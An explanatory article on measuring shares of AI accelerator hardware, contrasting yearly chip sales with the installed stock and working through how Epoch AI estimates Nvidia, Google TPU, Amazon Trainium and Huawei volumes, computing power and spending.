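# Measuring shares of AI hardware: yearly chip sales versus the installed stock of computing power

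## Yearly chip sales and the installed stock of computing power

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. A few companies design nearly all of these chips, and investors, governments and researchers regularly ask what share of the world's AI hardware one company or country has. The published answers for the end of 2025 seem hard to reconcile. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American data-centre companies known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of that power, as Epoch AI calculated from a companion dataset. The five best-resourced developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) probably used less than half of it, according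 to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because they divide the same chips by who designed them, who owns them or who runs work on them. All of them are shares of chips accumulated over several years. Market-share figures in business news usually describe a year's or a quarter's sales, and a company's share of those sales can differ from its share of the installed stock.

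### What an accelerator does

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and so does inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. An accelerator does thousands of these small operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. The main families of accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. A leading chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's flagships cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Developers link thousands of accelerators in data centres to train a single model.

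### Flow and stock

Economists call a quantity measured over a period a flow and one measured at a single moment a stock. The cars sold this year are a flow, and the cars on the road on 31 December are a stock. A carmaker that became popular only recently has a larger share of sales than of cars on the road, and the opposite is true of a maker in decline. For AI hardware, the flow is the chips that designers sell or deliver during a period, such as those they shipped in 2025. The installed stock is all the accelerators delivered so far and not yet retired.

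A company's share of yearly sales can differ more from its share of the installed stock when the year's sales make up a smaller part of that stock. If a year's car sales make up one-fifteenth of the cars in use at the end of the year, a new maker with 30% of those sales ends the year with 2% of the cars in use. The stock of AI chips has been growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips sold that year made up two-thirds of all the computing power sold by the end of it. A designer that started 2025 with nothing and took 30% of the year's sales would have ended it with 20% of the stock.

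At this pace of growth, a company's share of recent sales is closer to its share of the stock than the car comparison suggests. Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the computing power that the leading designers sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Epoch AI put its share of the accumulated total at over 66%. The resemblance weakens as growth slows. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew by only half in a year, just a third of it would be new, and a firm that had bought heavily in earlier years would keep a large share even if it bought little that year.

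### Designers, owners and users

The designer is the company that designs the chip. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, but to other companies' designs, so shares by designer leave it out. The owner is the company that holds the chip, usually in its own data centre. The user is the company whose work runs on it. One firm can fill all of these roles, as Google does when it trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. More often the roles are split. When OpenAI rents Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, Nvidia is the designer, Microsoft the owner and OpenAI the user. Anthropic, another frontier developer, gets much of its computing power from Trainium chips that Amazon designed and owns.

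Rankings of companies by computing power depend heavily on whether rented chips are counted for the owner or the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented computing power to the cloud company that rents it out, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely register as owners, although both are among the largest users in the world. The user of a chip can also change after it is sold. In 2026 the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. The deal moved a large block of computing power from one frontier developer to another without any sale of chips or change of owner.

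For countries, location also matters, since American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips' cumulative computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the institute's later conclusion, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The gap between 5% and 10% is not evidence of growth, because the estimates cover different periods and use different methods, and the ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled in past US export controls.

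### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips requires a common unit, because a new flagship can do many times the arithmetic of an old chip or a cut-down one. Most public estimates now use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is a multiplication:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

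"8-bit" means each number takes up eight binary digits. The format is coarse, but the large AI companies now use it widely for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. The ratio comes from specification sheets, and a chip's speed on real work also depends on its memory and its links to other chips.

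### Who asks, and why

Investors mostly follow chip sales in dollars, because sales become revenue and profit. *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (Fierce Network, 2026) reported that Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, had AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, and forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. Such figures are useful for judging a chip company's orders, but they are little help in predicting who will have the most computing power next year.

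Competition authorities commonly start from shares of sales when judging whether one seller has enough of a market to raise prices or shut out rivals.

Export-control officials want to know how much computing power a rival state can gather, which depends on both what it already has and what it newly acquires. A January 2026 US rule lets officials license sales to China of the Nvidia H200, an upgraded H100, but caps those exports at 50% of the chip's cumulative US sales, according to Epoch AI. The limit on exports to China therefore rises as US sales accumulate. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply that year.

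Researchers who follow AI progress want to know who can train frontier models, and for that purpose a chip bought two years ago still counts if it is running and the developer has access to it.

### How large the stock is

Epoch AI estimates that the designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to the same article, the stock tripled in 2025 and that year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, which implies that roughly 13 million H100e were sold in 2025, 5 million in 2024, and less than 2 million in all earlier years. The number of physical chips is also about 20 million, but only because large numbers of weaker chips happen to offset the newest Nvidia models, each of which counts for about two and a half H100s.

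Epoch AI builds the total from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports on the largest chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that older chips make up little of the total. The split by year supports this, since about nine-tenths of the computing power dates from 2024 and 2025. The estimates are imprecise. For most individual chips, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

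The 20 million also includes chips still in crates or half-built halls. The operating stock is the part that is powered on in data centres. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to service, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025; if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. This delay matters to the opening puzzle because the hyperscalers' 71% is a share of chips sold, whereas Epoch AI compared the developers' use with chips in operation. The median estimates for the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. "Less than half" therefore holds only if the delay between sale and service is fairly short.

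Older totals are still in circulation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e when the sales data launched in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. The January data covered only part of the last quarter of 2025, which accounts for some of the difference. Revisions, some upward and some downward, account for more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists a January change that raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, and a March change that cut the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. The March change lowered Amazon's estimated share of the stock even though no chips went out of service.

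TPU shipments through Broadcom reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, about double what Google shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The leading designers together sold about 4.5 million H100e in that last quarter of 2025. If their sales then grew at the 2.5-fold yearly rate, the cumulative total passed 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, double its level nine months earlier. This figure is a projection, but it agrees with the 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI reported in November.

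## Sharing out a year's sales by revenue, units and computing power

Analysts can divide a period's chip sales among designers by number of chips, revenue or total computing power. The resulting shares can differ by more than 30 percentage points. Nvidia accounted for 47% of the AI chips that the five leading designers delivered between July and September 2024, 61% of their computing power and 80% of the money spent on them.

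### One quarter worked through

These shares come from a table that Epoch AI built in January 2026, with a row for each chip model in each calendar quarter. Each row gives an estimated number of chips, their combined H100e and a price per chip. Spending is the number of chips times the price. Nvidia has two rows for the third quarter of 2024. One covers 791,332 H100 and H200 chips, which provide the same number of H100e and, at $25,000 each, cost $19.8 billion. The other covers the H20, a heavily cut-down chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia sold 274,454 of those at about $12,000 each, for $3.3 billion, but they provided only 41,050 H100e.

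Nvidia's total for the quarter is therefore 1.07 million chips, 832,000 H100e and $23.1 billion. Google's three TPU models come to 559,000 chips, 183,000 H100e and $2.1 billion. With Amazon, AMD and Huawei included, the quarter's sales add up to 2.25 million chips, 1.36 million H100e and $28.9 billion. Dividing each company's figures by these totals gives its shares. Nvidia's shares for the whole of 2024 were similar to those for the quarter, at 45% of the chips, 63% of the computing power and 79% of the spending.

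The latest complete quarter in that version of the table is the third quarter of 2025. The shares below are rounded, so some columns do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Designer | Chips, Q3 2024 | H100e, Q3 2024 | Spending, Q3 2024 | Chips, Q3 2025 | H100e, Q3 2025 | Spending, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 61% | 80% | 38% | 61% | 77% |
| Google | 25% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 20% | 7% |
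| Amazon | 17% | 10% | 2% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| AMD | 6% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 7% |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier, and its share of chips sold fell by nine points. Its share of computing power stayed the same because it had moved most of its sales to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e. Google's share of computing power rose from 13% to 20%, while its share of spending stayed at 7%.

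Amazon's rows are the least reliable because they predate the March 2026 cut to the Trainium2 estimate. A newer Epoch AI series estimates spending on Trainium2 at $1.17 billion in the third quarter of 2025, compared with $2.3 billion in the January table. At $4,000 a chip, that means about 290,000 chips instead of 575,000. If nothing else in the table changes, Nvidia's shares for the quarter become 43% of chips, 64% of computing power and 79% of spending. Its share of chips changes most because Trainium2 is cheap and Amazon orders it in large numbers.

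The table has no price for Amazon's older chips, the first Trainium and the Inferentia, so they added nothing to the spending total, though they made up 11% of all chips delivered in the third quarter of 2024. The omission matters little, because even at Trainium2's price of $4,000 each they would have added $1 billion and lowered Nvidia's share of spending from 80% to 77%.

Google's volumes are uncertain too, since the company does not disclose them. Nvidia's share of chips in that quarter would be 42% if all three TPU models were at the top of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, and 53% if all three were at the bottom. Nvidia's share of spending is more certain because Nvidia reports its revenue. Epoch AI infers the number of chips by dividing that revenue by an estimated price, so an error in the price mostly affects the chip count.

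### From chips to computing power

A designer's share of computing power is its share of chips multiplied by the ratio of its average chip's computing power to the market average. In the third quarter of 2025, chips sold averaged 1.44 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's averaged 2.30 H100e, so its 38% share of chips amounted to 61% of the computing power. Google's TPUs averaged 1.02 H100e and accounted for 29% of chips but 20% of computing power.

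Shares of units and shares of computing power differ because some chips are cheap and weak. Google's TPU v5e has a fifth of the computing power of an H100. In the third quarter of 2024, it made up 64% of the TPUs that Google received but 39% of their computing power. Nvidia's H20 similarly accounted for a quarter of the company's chips in that period but 5% of their computing power. When the US government stopped H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia lost many unit sales but very little computing power.

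The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a package containing several. A Blackwell GPU has two dies in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that he was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million. Counting dies for Nvidia but packages for every other designer would raise Nvidia's share of units in the third quarter of 2025 from 38% to 53%, without any change in computing power.

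Growth rates also differ between the measures. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while Epoch AI found that their total computing power doubled because the mix had shifted to more powerful TPUs.

### From computing power to money

Shares of computing power convert to shares of spending in the same way, using the price per H100e instead of the computing power per chip. Buyers of Nvidia's chips paid about $16,600 per H100e in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of $13,100 for all chips, so Nvidia's chips made up 61% of the computing power but 77% of the spending. Google paid about $4,500 per H100e for its TPUs, which made up 20% of the computing power and 7% of the spending.

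Much of the difference is profit. Gross margin is the share of a selling price left after production costs, so a company with a 75% gross margin charges four times what its goods cost to make. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost about $6,400 to make, and the January table lists it at $37,000. That price is somewhat higher than a bare chip's because Nvidia sells many Blackwells inside larger systems, but most of it is still margin.

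Google does not pay such a price for its own chips, because it buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom for the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. Epoch AI assumes that this margin is between 50% and 65%, so Google pays 2 to 2.9 times what the chips cost to make. This payment serves as the transfer price, the accounting term for the value a company puts on goods it supplies to itself, and it includes no profit for Google. Google earns its profit later, when it rents the chips out through its cloud business or uses them in its own products. Amazon's Trainium is valued the same way. Epoch AI warns that these prices make both companies' chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

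Lower margins appear to explain only part of Google's low share of spending. If Broadcom had charged a 75% margin, close to Nvidia's, Google's bill for the third quarter of 2025 would have been between $5.0 billion and $7.1 billion instead of $3.6 billion. Its share of spending would have been roughly 9% to 13%, still well below its 20% share of computing power. So TPUs must also cost less to produce per unit of peak 8-bit arithmetic, or Nvidia must earn more than 75% on its flagship chips. Epoch AI's figures suggest some of both. Production costs are about $2,500 per H100e for the B200 and roughly $1,600 to $2,200 for Google's TPUs.

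Based on Epoch AI's chip prices alone, Google's TPUv7 costs 66% less per H100e than Nvidia's B200. The gap is smaller when the full cost of owning a system is included. The analyst Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, estimated that the total cost of a TPUv7 system is 44% lower than that of a comparable Nvidia server.

For chips sold in China, spending is a poor guide to how much computing power the buyers received. Huawei had 3% of the computing power in the third quarter of 2025 but 7% of the spending, because its customers paid about $28,000 per H100e, far more than Nvidia's did. Buyers of the H20 paid around $80,000 per H100e in 2024. Chinese companies had few alternatives because US export rules kept them from buying better chips. Memory, which the H100e measure leaves out, also adds to a chip's value.

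Google's share of spending may soon rise for reasons unrelated to production. TPUs went almost entirely to Google until 2026, but Broadcom now ships them for Anthropic as well, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. An outside buyer may well pay more for the same chip than Google does. Once such sales enter its data, Epoch AI plans to use an average price across all TPU customers. Each TPU sold at a higher price will then add more to Google's share of spending but the same amount of computing power.

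### What analysts and companies publish for 2025 and 2026

Published totals differ in what they count as the market. In its *Narrative* (2026), the semiconductor research firm TechInsights put sales of AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and expected $220 billion for the year. The total includes GPUs, custom chips and the ordinary processors (CPUs) that work beside them, but not networking equipment or finished servers. TechInsights expects the market to pass $500 billion by 2028.

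Epoch AI's newer spending series gives a total of $196 billion for 2025, in constant dollars. It covers accelerators only and values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies paid for them. Nvidia's chips account for $155 billion of that, or 79%. The same $155 billion is 70% of TechInsights' $220 billion total. The percentages differ only because the two totals include different products.

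In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's chips accounted for 80% of spending in Epoch AI's newer series and 65.5% of computing power in Voronoi's report. Google had 22% of the computing power, or 976,000 H100e.

Forecasts for Google's chips usually come as a number of units. Peddie reported that forecasts of TPU production in 2026 had jumped from about 2 million chips to about 4 million, with 5 million expected in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 correspond to 3.2 million a year. These figures cover only Google's chips, so calculating a market share also requires figures for the rest of the market. A TPU in 2028 will also probably have much more computing power than one in 2026.

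Company accounts give actual revenue, but in categories that suit the company's own business. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That figure includes chips and servers, which Nvidia calls compute, and the switches and cables that connect chips, which it calls networking. In the same quarter of 2025, networking made up $8.2 billion of the $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking revenue had grown by 162% in a year and compute revenue by 56%, so networking's share had risen from about a tenth to about a sixth, and growth in data-centre revenue overstated growth in chip sales. If networking was still a sixth of the total in the latest quarter, compute brought in about $90 billion.

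Broadcom's $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue, for a fiscal quarter that ended around the start of August 2026, includes TPUs, networking chips and custom accelerators for other customers, among them OpenAI and Meta, though it is sometimes read as a figure for TPUs alone. A ranking of companies by revenue would list Broadcom and leave out Google, because Google is mostly a buyer of TPUs.

Most of Nvidia's chips reach data centres inside servers that other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble or sell. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a rack of 72 GB200 chips, a common Blackwell configuration, costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million. That is $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, compared with the $37,000 that Epoch AI uses for the chip itself. A market total that counts servers is therefore larger than one that counts only chips. If the analyst also credits each server to the company that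 sold it, the value of the Nvidia chips in a server sold by Dell counts towards Dell's share.

### Where "80 to 90%" comes from

Commentators often put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 90%. Sales data for the third quarter of 2025 can give a figure in that range or far outside it, even when everyone agrees on how many chips Nvidia sold. The table below uses Epoch AI's January estimates, except where it lists TechInsights' $58 billion total.

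| How the share is calculated, Q3 2025 | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, five designers | 38% |
| Computing power in H100e, five designers | 61% |
| Nvidia's compute revenue ÷ TechInsights' total | 74% |
| Spending on chips, with in-house chips at cost | 77% |
| Spending on chips, without Google's and Amazon's | 87% |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, including networking ÷ TechInsights' total | 88% |
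| Spending on Nvidia's and AMD's chips only | 95% |

The simplest way to reach 87% is to leave out the chips that Google and Amazon order for themselves. This is reasonable for measuring how much choice a company has when buying accelerators, since neither Google nor Amazon sold its chips to outside buyers at the time. But it removes 30% of the quarter's H100e, so it is a bad way to estimate how much computing power exists.

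The 88% is less reliable because it divides revenue that includes networking by a total that excludes it, which alone adds 14 points. Both the 88% and the 74% also slightly overstate Nvidia's share, because sales were growing fast and Nvidia's quarter ended on 26 October, almost a month after TechInsights' quarter. Readers can usually tell which kind of share a figure in this range is by checking whether the numerator is Nvidia's data-centre revenue and whether the denominator includes TPUs.

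The newest accounts allow a rough check on whether the range still holds. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for a quarter that ended around the start of November 2026, about a week after Nvidia's. Nvidia's $107.6 billion is 83% of the two figures combined. Both include networking, so the comparison is fairer than the 88% above, but it relies on a forecast for Broadcom and leaves out AMD, Huawei and Amazon's Trainium. If Broadcom's customers still pay much less per H100e than Nvidia's do, Nvidia's share of the computing power sold in those months was well below 83%.

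## How chip counts are estimated from company accounts

Chip designers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold. Of the six designers that Epoch AI now tracks, only Cambricon, a small Beijing company, gives a yearly count in its accounts. Nvidia and Amazon have announced a few rounded totals, and Google has announced none.

For most chip designers, Epoch AI estimates how much customers spent on the company's AI chips, splits that sum among chip models, and divides each part by the model's estimated price to get a chip count. An error at any step carries through to the count, and so to every designer's share.

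### Dividing Nvidia's revenue by price

Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue for the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. Nvidia does not consistently split the rest by chip model, so Epoch AI estimates the split mostly from Nvidia executives' remarks when presenting results to investors.

In the last quarter of that fiscal year, Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, about a third of the quarter's total, so the total was about $33 billion. The H20 made up roughly 13% of sales during the months when Nvidia could export it to China. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and H200, which belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The table divides each part of the revenue by the midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for the chip.

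| Quarter to 26 January 2025 | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 295,000 | 739,000 |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | $17.7 billion | $28,200 | 628,000 | 628,000 |
| H20 | $4.3 billion | $12,200 | 352,000 | 53,000 |

The H20 row uses an average over more than a year, and the Hopper row is the remainder, so both are rougher than the Blackwell row.

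The Blackwell price is an estimate. Analysts' prices for a rack of 72 chips run from $2.6 million (the bank HSBC) to $3.5 million (the research firm SemiAnalysis), or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but only part of that money counts as Nvidia's compute revenue. Epoch AI concluded that Nvidia's compute revenue per chip was $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". With the wider range, $11 billion corresponds to between 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

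Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match the calendar, so Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales were even throughout each quarter. Of the 91 days in this quarter, 65 fell in 2024, which puts 71% of the Blackwell chips in that year. After a deduction for software and cloud revenue, this gives about 205,000 chips. The January 2026 table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 201,198. Blackwell had only just launched, and Nvidia probably shipped more of the chips in January than in November, so the assumption of even sales probably puts too many of them in 2024.

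Mistakes in how revenue is split between chip models affect estimates of computing power more than estimates of chip numbers. If Nvidia earned $1 billion less from Hopper than the table assumes and $1 billion more from Blackwell, it sold about 35,000 fewer Hopper chips and 27,000 more Blackwells. The actual total would be 8,000 chips lower than the estimate, but computing power would be about 32,000 H100e higher.

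Epoch AI's January table estimates spending by valuing each Hopper chip at $25,000, but the sales model counted the 2024 chips by dividing revenue by about $28,200. The table therefore understates Nvidia's revenue. Using $28,200 for both the chip count and the spending estimate would raise Nvidia's share of spending in the third quarter of 2024 from 80% to just over 81%.

The same method is weaker for AMD, whose accounts combine AI chips with ordinary server processors. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it gave no such total for 2025. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 40% to 53% of AMD's data-centre revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. The chip count also depends on an estimated price, which adds to the uncertainty.

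### Nvidia's totals as a check

Huang's late-2025 totals, which exclude sales to China, provide a direct test of the Nvidia model. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell packages through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by only 2%. The gap in computing power is wider, about 8%, because the model has fewer Blackwells and each counts for about 2.5 H100e. Huang's figures come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to about 10.7 million. Raising Nvidia's computing power by 8% would lift a 61% share to about 63%.

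The Hopper figure is weaker confirmation than it looks. Huang said the 4 million chips had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. After the fix, its Hopper count apparently exceeded Nvidia's disclosure, so it raised its price assumptions until the total was almost back to its earlier level. The disclosure therefore helped set the prices that produce the 4.3 million estimate.

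Blackwell is the more independent test, and the model's estimate for it was 15% low. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because Huang's original figure was 6 million dies and the model's 2.54 million chips would contain only about 5 million. The assumed prices may be too high. The model implies about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, or $39,400 per chip, while the same revenue spread over 3 million chips would be about $33,400 per chip. Cheaper versions of Blackwell, which the model leaves out, could account for some of that difference.

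The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper. Removing its 300,000 surplus Hopper chips would free roughly $8 billion of revenue, enough for about 215,000 more Blackwells, which would close nearly half of the Blackwell gap. However, Epoch AI considers Nvidia's remarks on the split fairly specific and has left the difference unresolved.

### Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's accounts

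Estimates of TPU counts start from Broadcom's revenue. In its 2024 fiscal year, Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of this revenue and networking chips the rest, so custom accelerators brought in $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending and attributes the remaining $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google.

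For 2025, the calculation starts from $20 billion of AI revenue, about $13 billion of it from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of that, or roughly $12 billion, to Google. As a check, it increased the 2024 figure by 75%, the growth in Google's capital spending, and got $12 billion to $13 billion. This assumes that Google spent the same fraction of its budget on TPUs in both years.

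To turn the money into chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU model costs to make. It adds up the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging, and the power parts, assembly and testing. For a TPUv7 the sum is $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's price then follows from its gross margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If a chip costs $5,000 to produce, the assumed margins of 50% to 65% imply prices of $10,000 to about $14,300, so the same revenue implies 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at 65%. The evidence for the margin comes mostly from hints on Broadcom's calls with investors. In 2025 executives indicated that custom accelerators had lower margins than the company's other products, and in early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45% to 50%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the TPUv7's price is $12,000, and other estimates range from $8,000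 to $13,000.

The last step is to split Google's spending among TPU models. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the split, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. In January 2026, the experts' feedback led Epoch AI to assume a lower margin for Broadcom and a faster switch by factories from one TPU model to the next. The revision raised Epoch AI's estimates of TPU units by 5%, spending by 3% and computing power by 36%.

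Estimated computing power can rise while the estimated number of chips falls, because chips differ in price and performance. In Epoch AI's table, $100 million buys either 37,000 TPU v5e chips, totaling 7,300 H100e, or 25,000 of the newer v6e, totaling 22,900 H100e. Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e therefore about triples the computing power and cuts the number of chips by about a third. If a 36% upward revision to a designer's computing power brings its market share to 20%, its share was between 15% and 16% before the revision, assuming other designers' totals are unchanged.

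### Broadcom's TPU shipments in 2026

Broadcom's TPU revenue no longer equals Google's spending, because Anthropic now buys TPUs too. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) described the deal in *TPUv7*. Of a million TPUs pledged to Anthropic, Broadcom would sell 400,000 TPUv7s directly, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google. The direct sale works out at $25,000 per chip, roughly twice the $12,000 Google pays, because the price includes the rest of the rack. An analyst who divided the $10 billion by $12,000 would count 833,000 chips instead of 400,000.

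In mid-2026 Broadcom also started shipping Jalapeno, an accelerator developed with OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Anyone estimating TPU volumes from Broadcom's accounts now has to subtract OpenAI's chips and price Anthropic's racks separately.

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs and 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, or 2.5 H100e per chip. The growth rates imply about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e in the second quarter, or 2.1 per chip. A TPUv7 counts for 2.3 H100e, so the average per chip rose from just below a TPUv7 to just above it. This is consistent with older models dropping out of shipments as Broadcom began shipping the new TPU v8i to Google. But the totals are rounded, which could account for the difference between 2.3 and 2.5.

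Broadcom's revenue gives a loose check on the estimate of 800,000 TPUs. If custom accelerators still brought in 65% to 70% of the $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue that Fierce Network reported, that is $10.9 billion to $11.7 billion, or about $14,000 per TPU. This is a little above Google's $12,000, which is plausible because the revenue also includes Anthropic's more expensive racks and OpenAI's chips. However, the periods may not match. Broadcom's fiscal quarter ended around the start of August. If Somala and You used calendar quarters, most of the chips belong to Broadcom's next fiscal quarter, when its revenue was probably higher.

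The estimate covers only the TPUs that Broadcom ships. Google is developing another version, the v8t, with the chip company MediaTek. When that version reaches data centres, Broadcom's accounts will no longer be enough to estimate Google's total.

### Amazon's disclosure

Amazon's accounts do not report its own chips separately, so Epoch AI first estimated their number from buildings. Satellite images and company statements suggested that two data-centre campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. These campuses form most of what Amazon calls Project Rainier. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI assumed that Project Rainier had 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. One version of this calculation gives 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 million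 to 2.7 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a higher figure of about 2.5 million, and noted in the table that it was relatively confident that shipments had exceeded 2 million.

On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number in March. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the total could be for early February instead of the end of December. These uncertainties could change the count by perhaps 10% in either direction, far less than the gap between 1.4 million and 2.5 million.

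If the two campuses had 1 million chips, as estimated, they held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, close to the maximum of 77% that the assumed shares allow (85% of 90%). The main error in the January estimate was probably assuming too many Trainium2 chips outside Project Rainier.

Amazon's disclosure did not cover its older chips. Figures from SemiAnalysis imply that Amazon produced about 200,000 of them in 2024, while an estimate by the research firm Omdia implies about 1 million. Epoch AI's January table uses 1 million. Using 200,000 instead raises Nvidia's share of chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 from 47% to 52%, but raises its share of computing power only from 61% to 63%, because the older chips each provide little computing power.

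### How far analysts disagree on Huawei

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' counts of two chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. For 2024, most sources put the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, but the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Estimates for 2025 differ more. SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 chips, most of them 910Cs. The broker Bernstein counted 700,000, split evenly between the two chips, and the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, giving most weight to SemiAnalysis because its work was the most detailed. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, whereas Huawei also used dies from TSMC and imported memory.

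Converted at Epoch AI's rates of about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C, the 2025 estimates compare as follows.

| Source of the estimate | 910B | 910C | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 558,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 394,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 71,000 to 154,000 |

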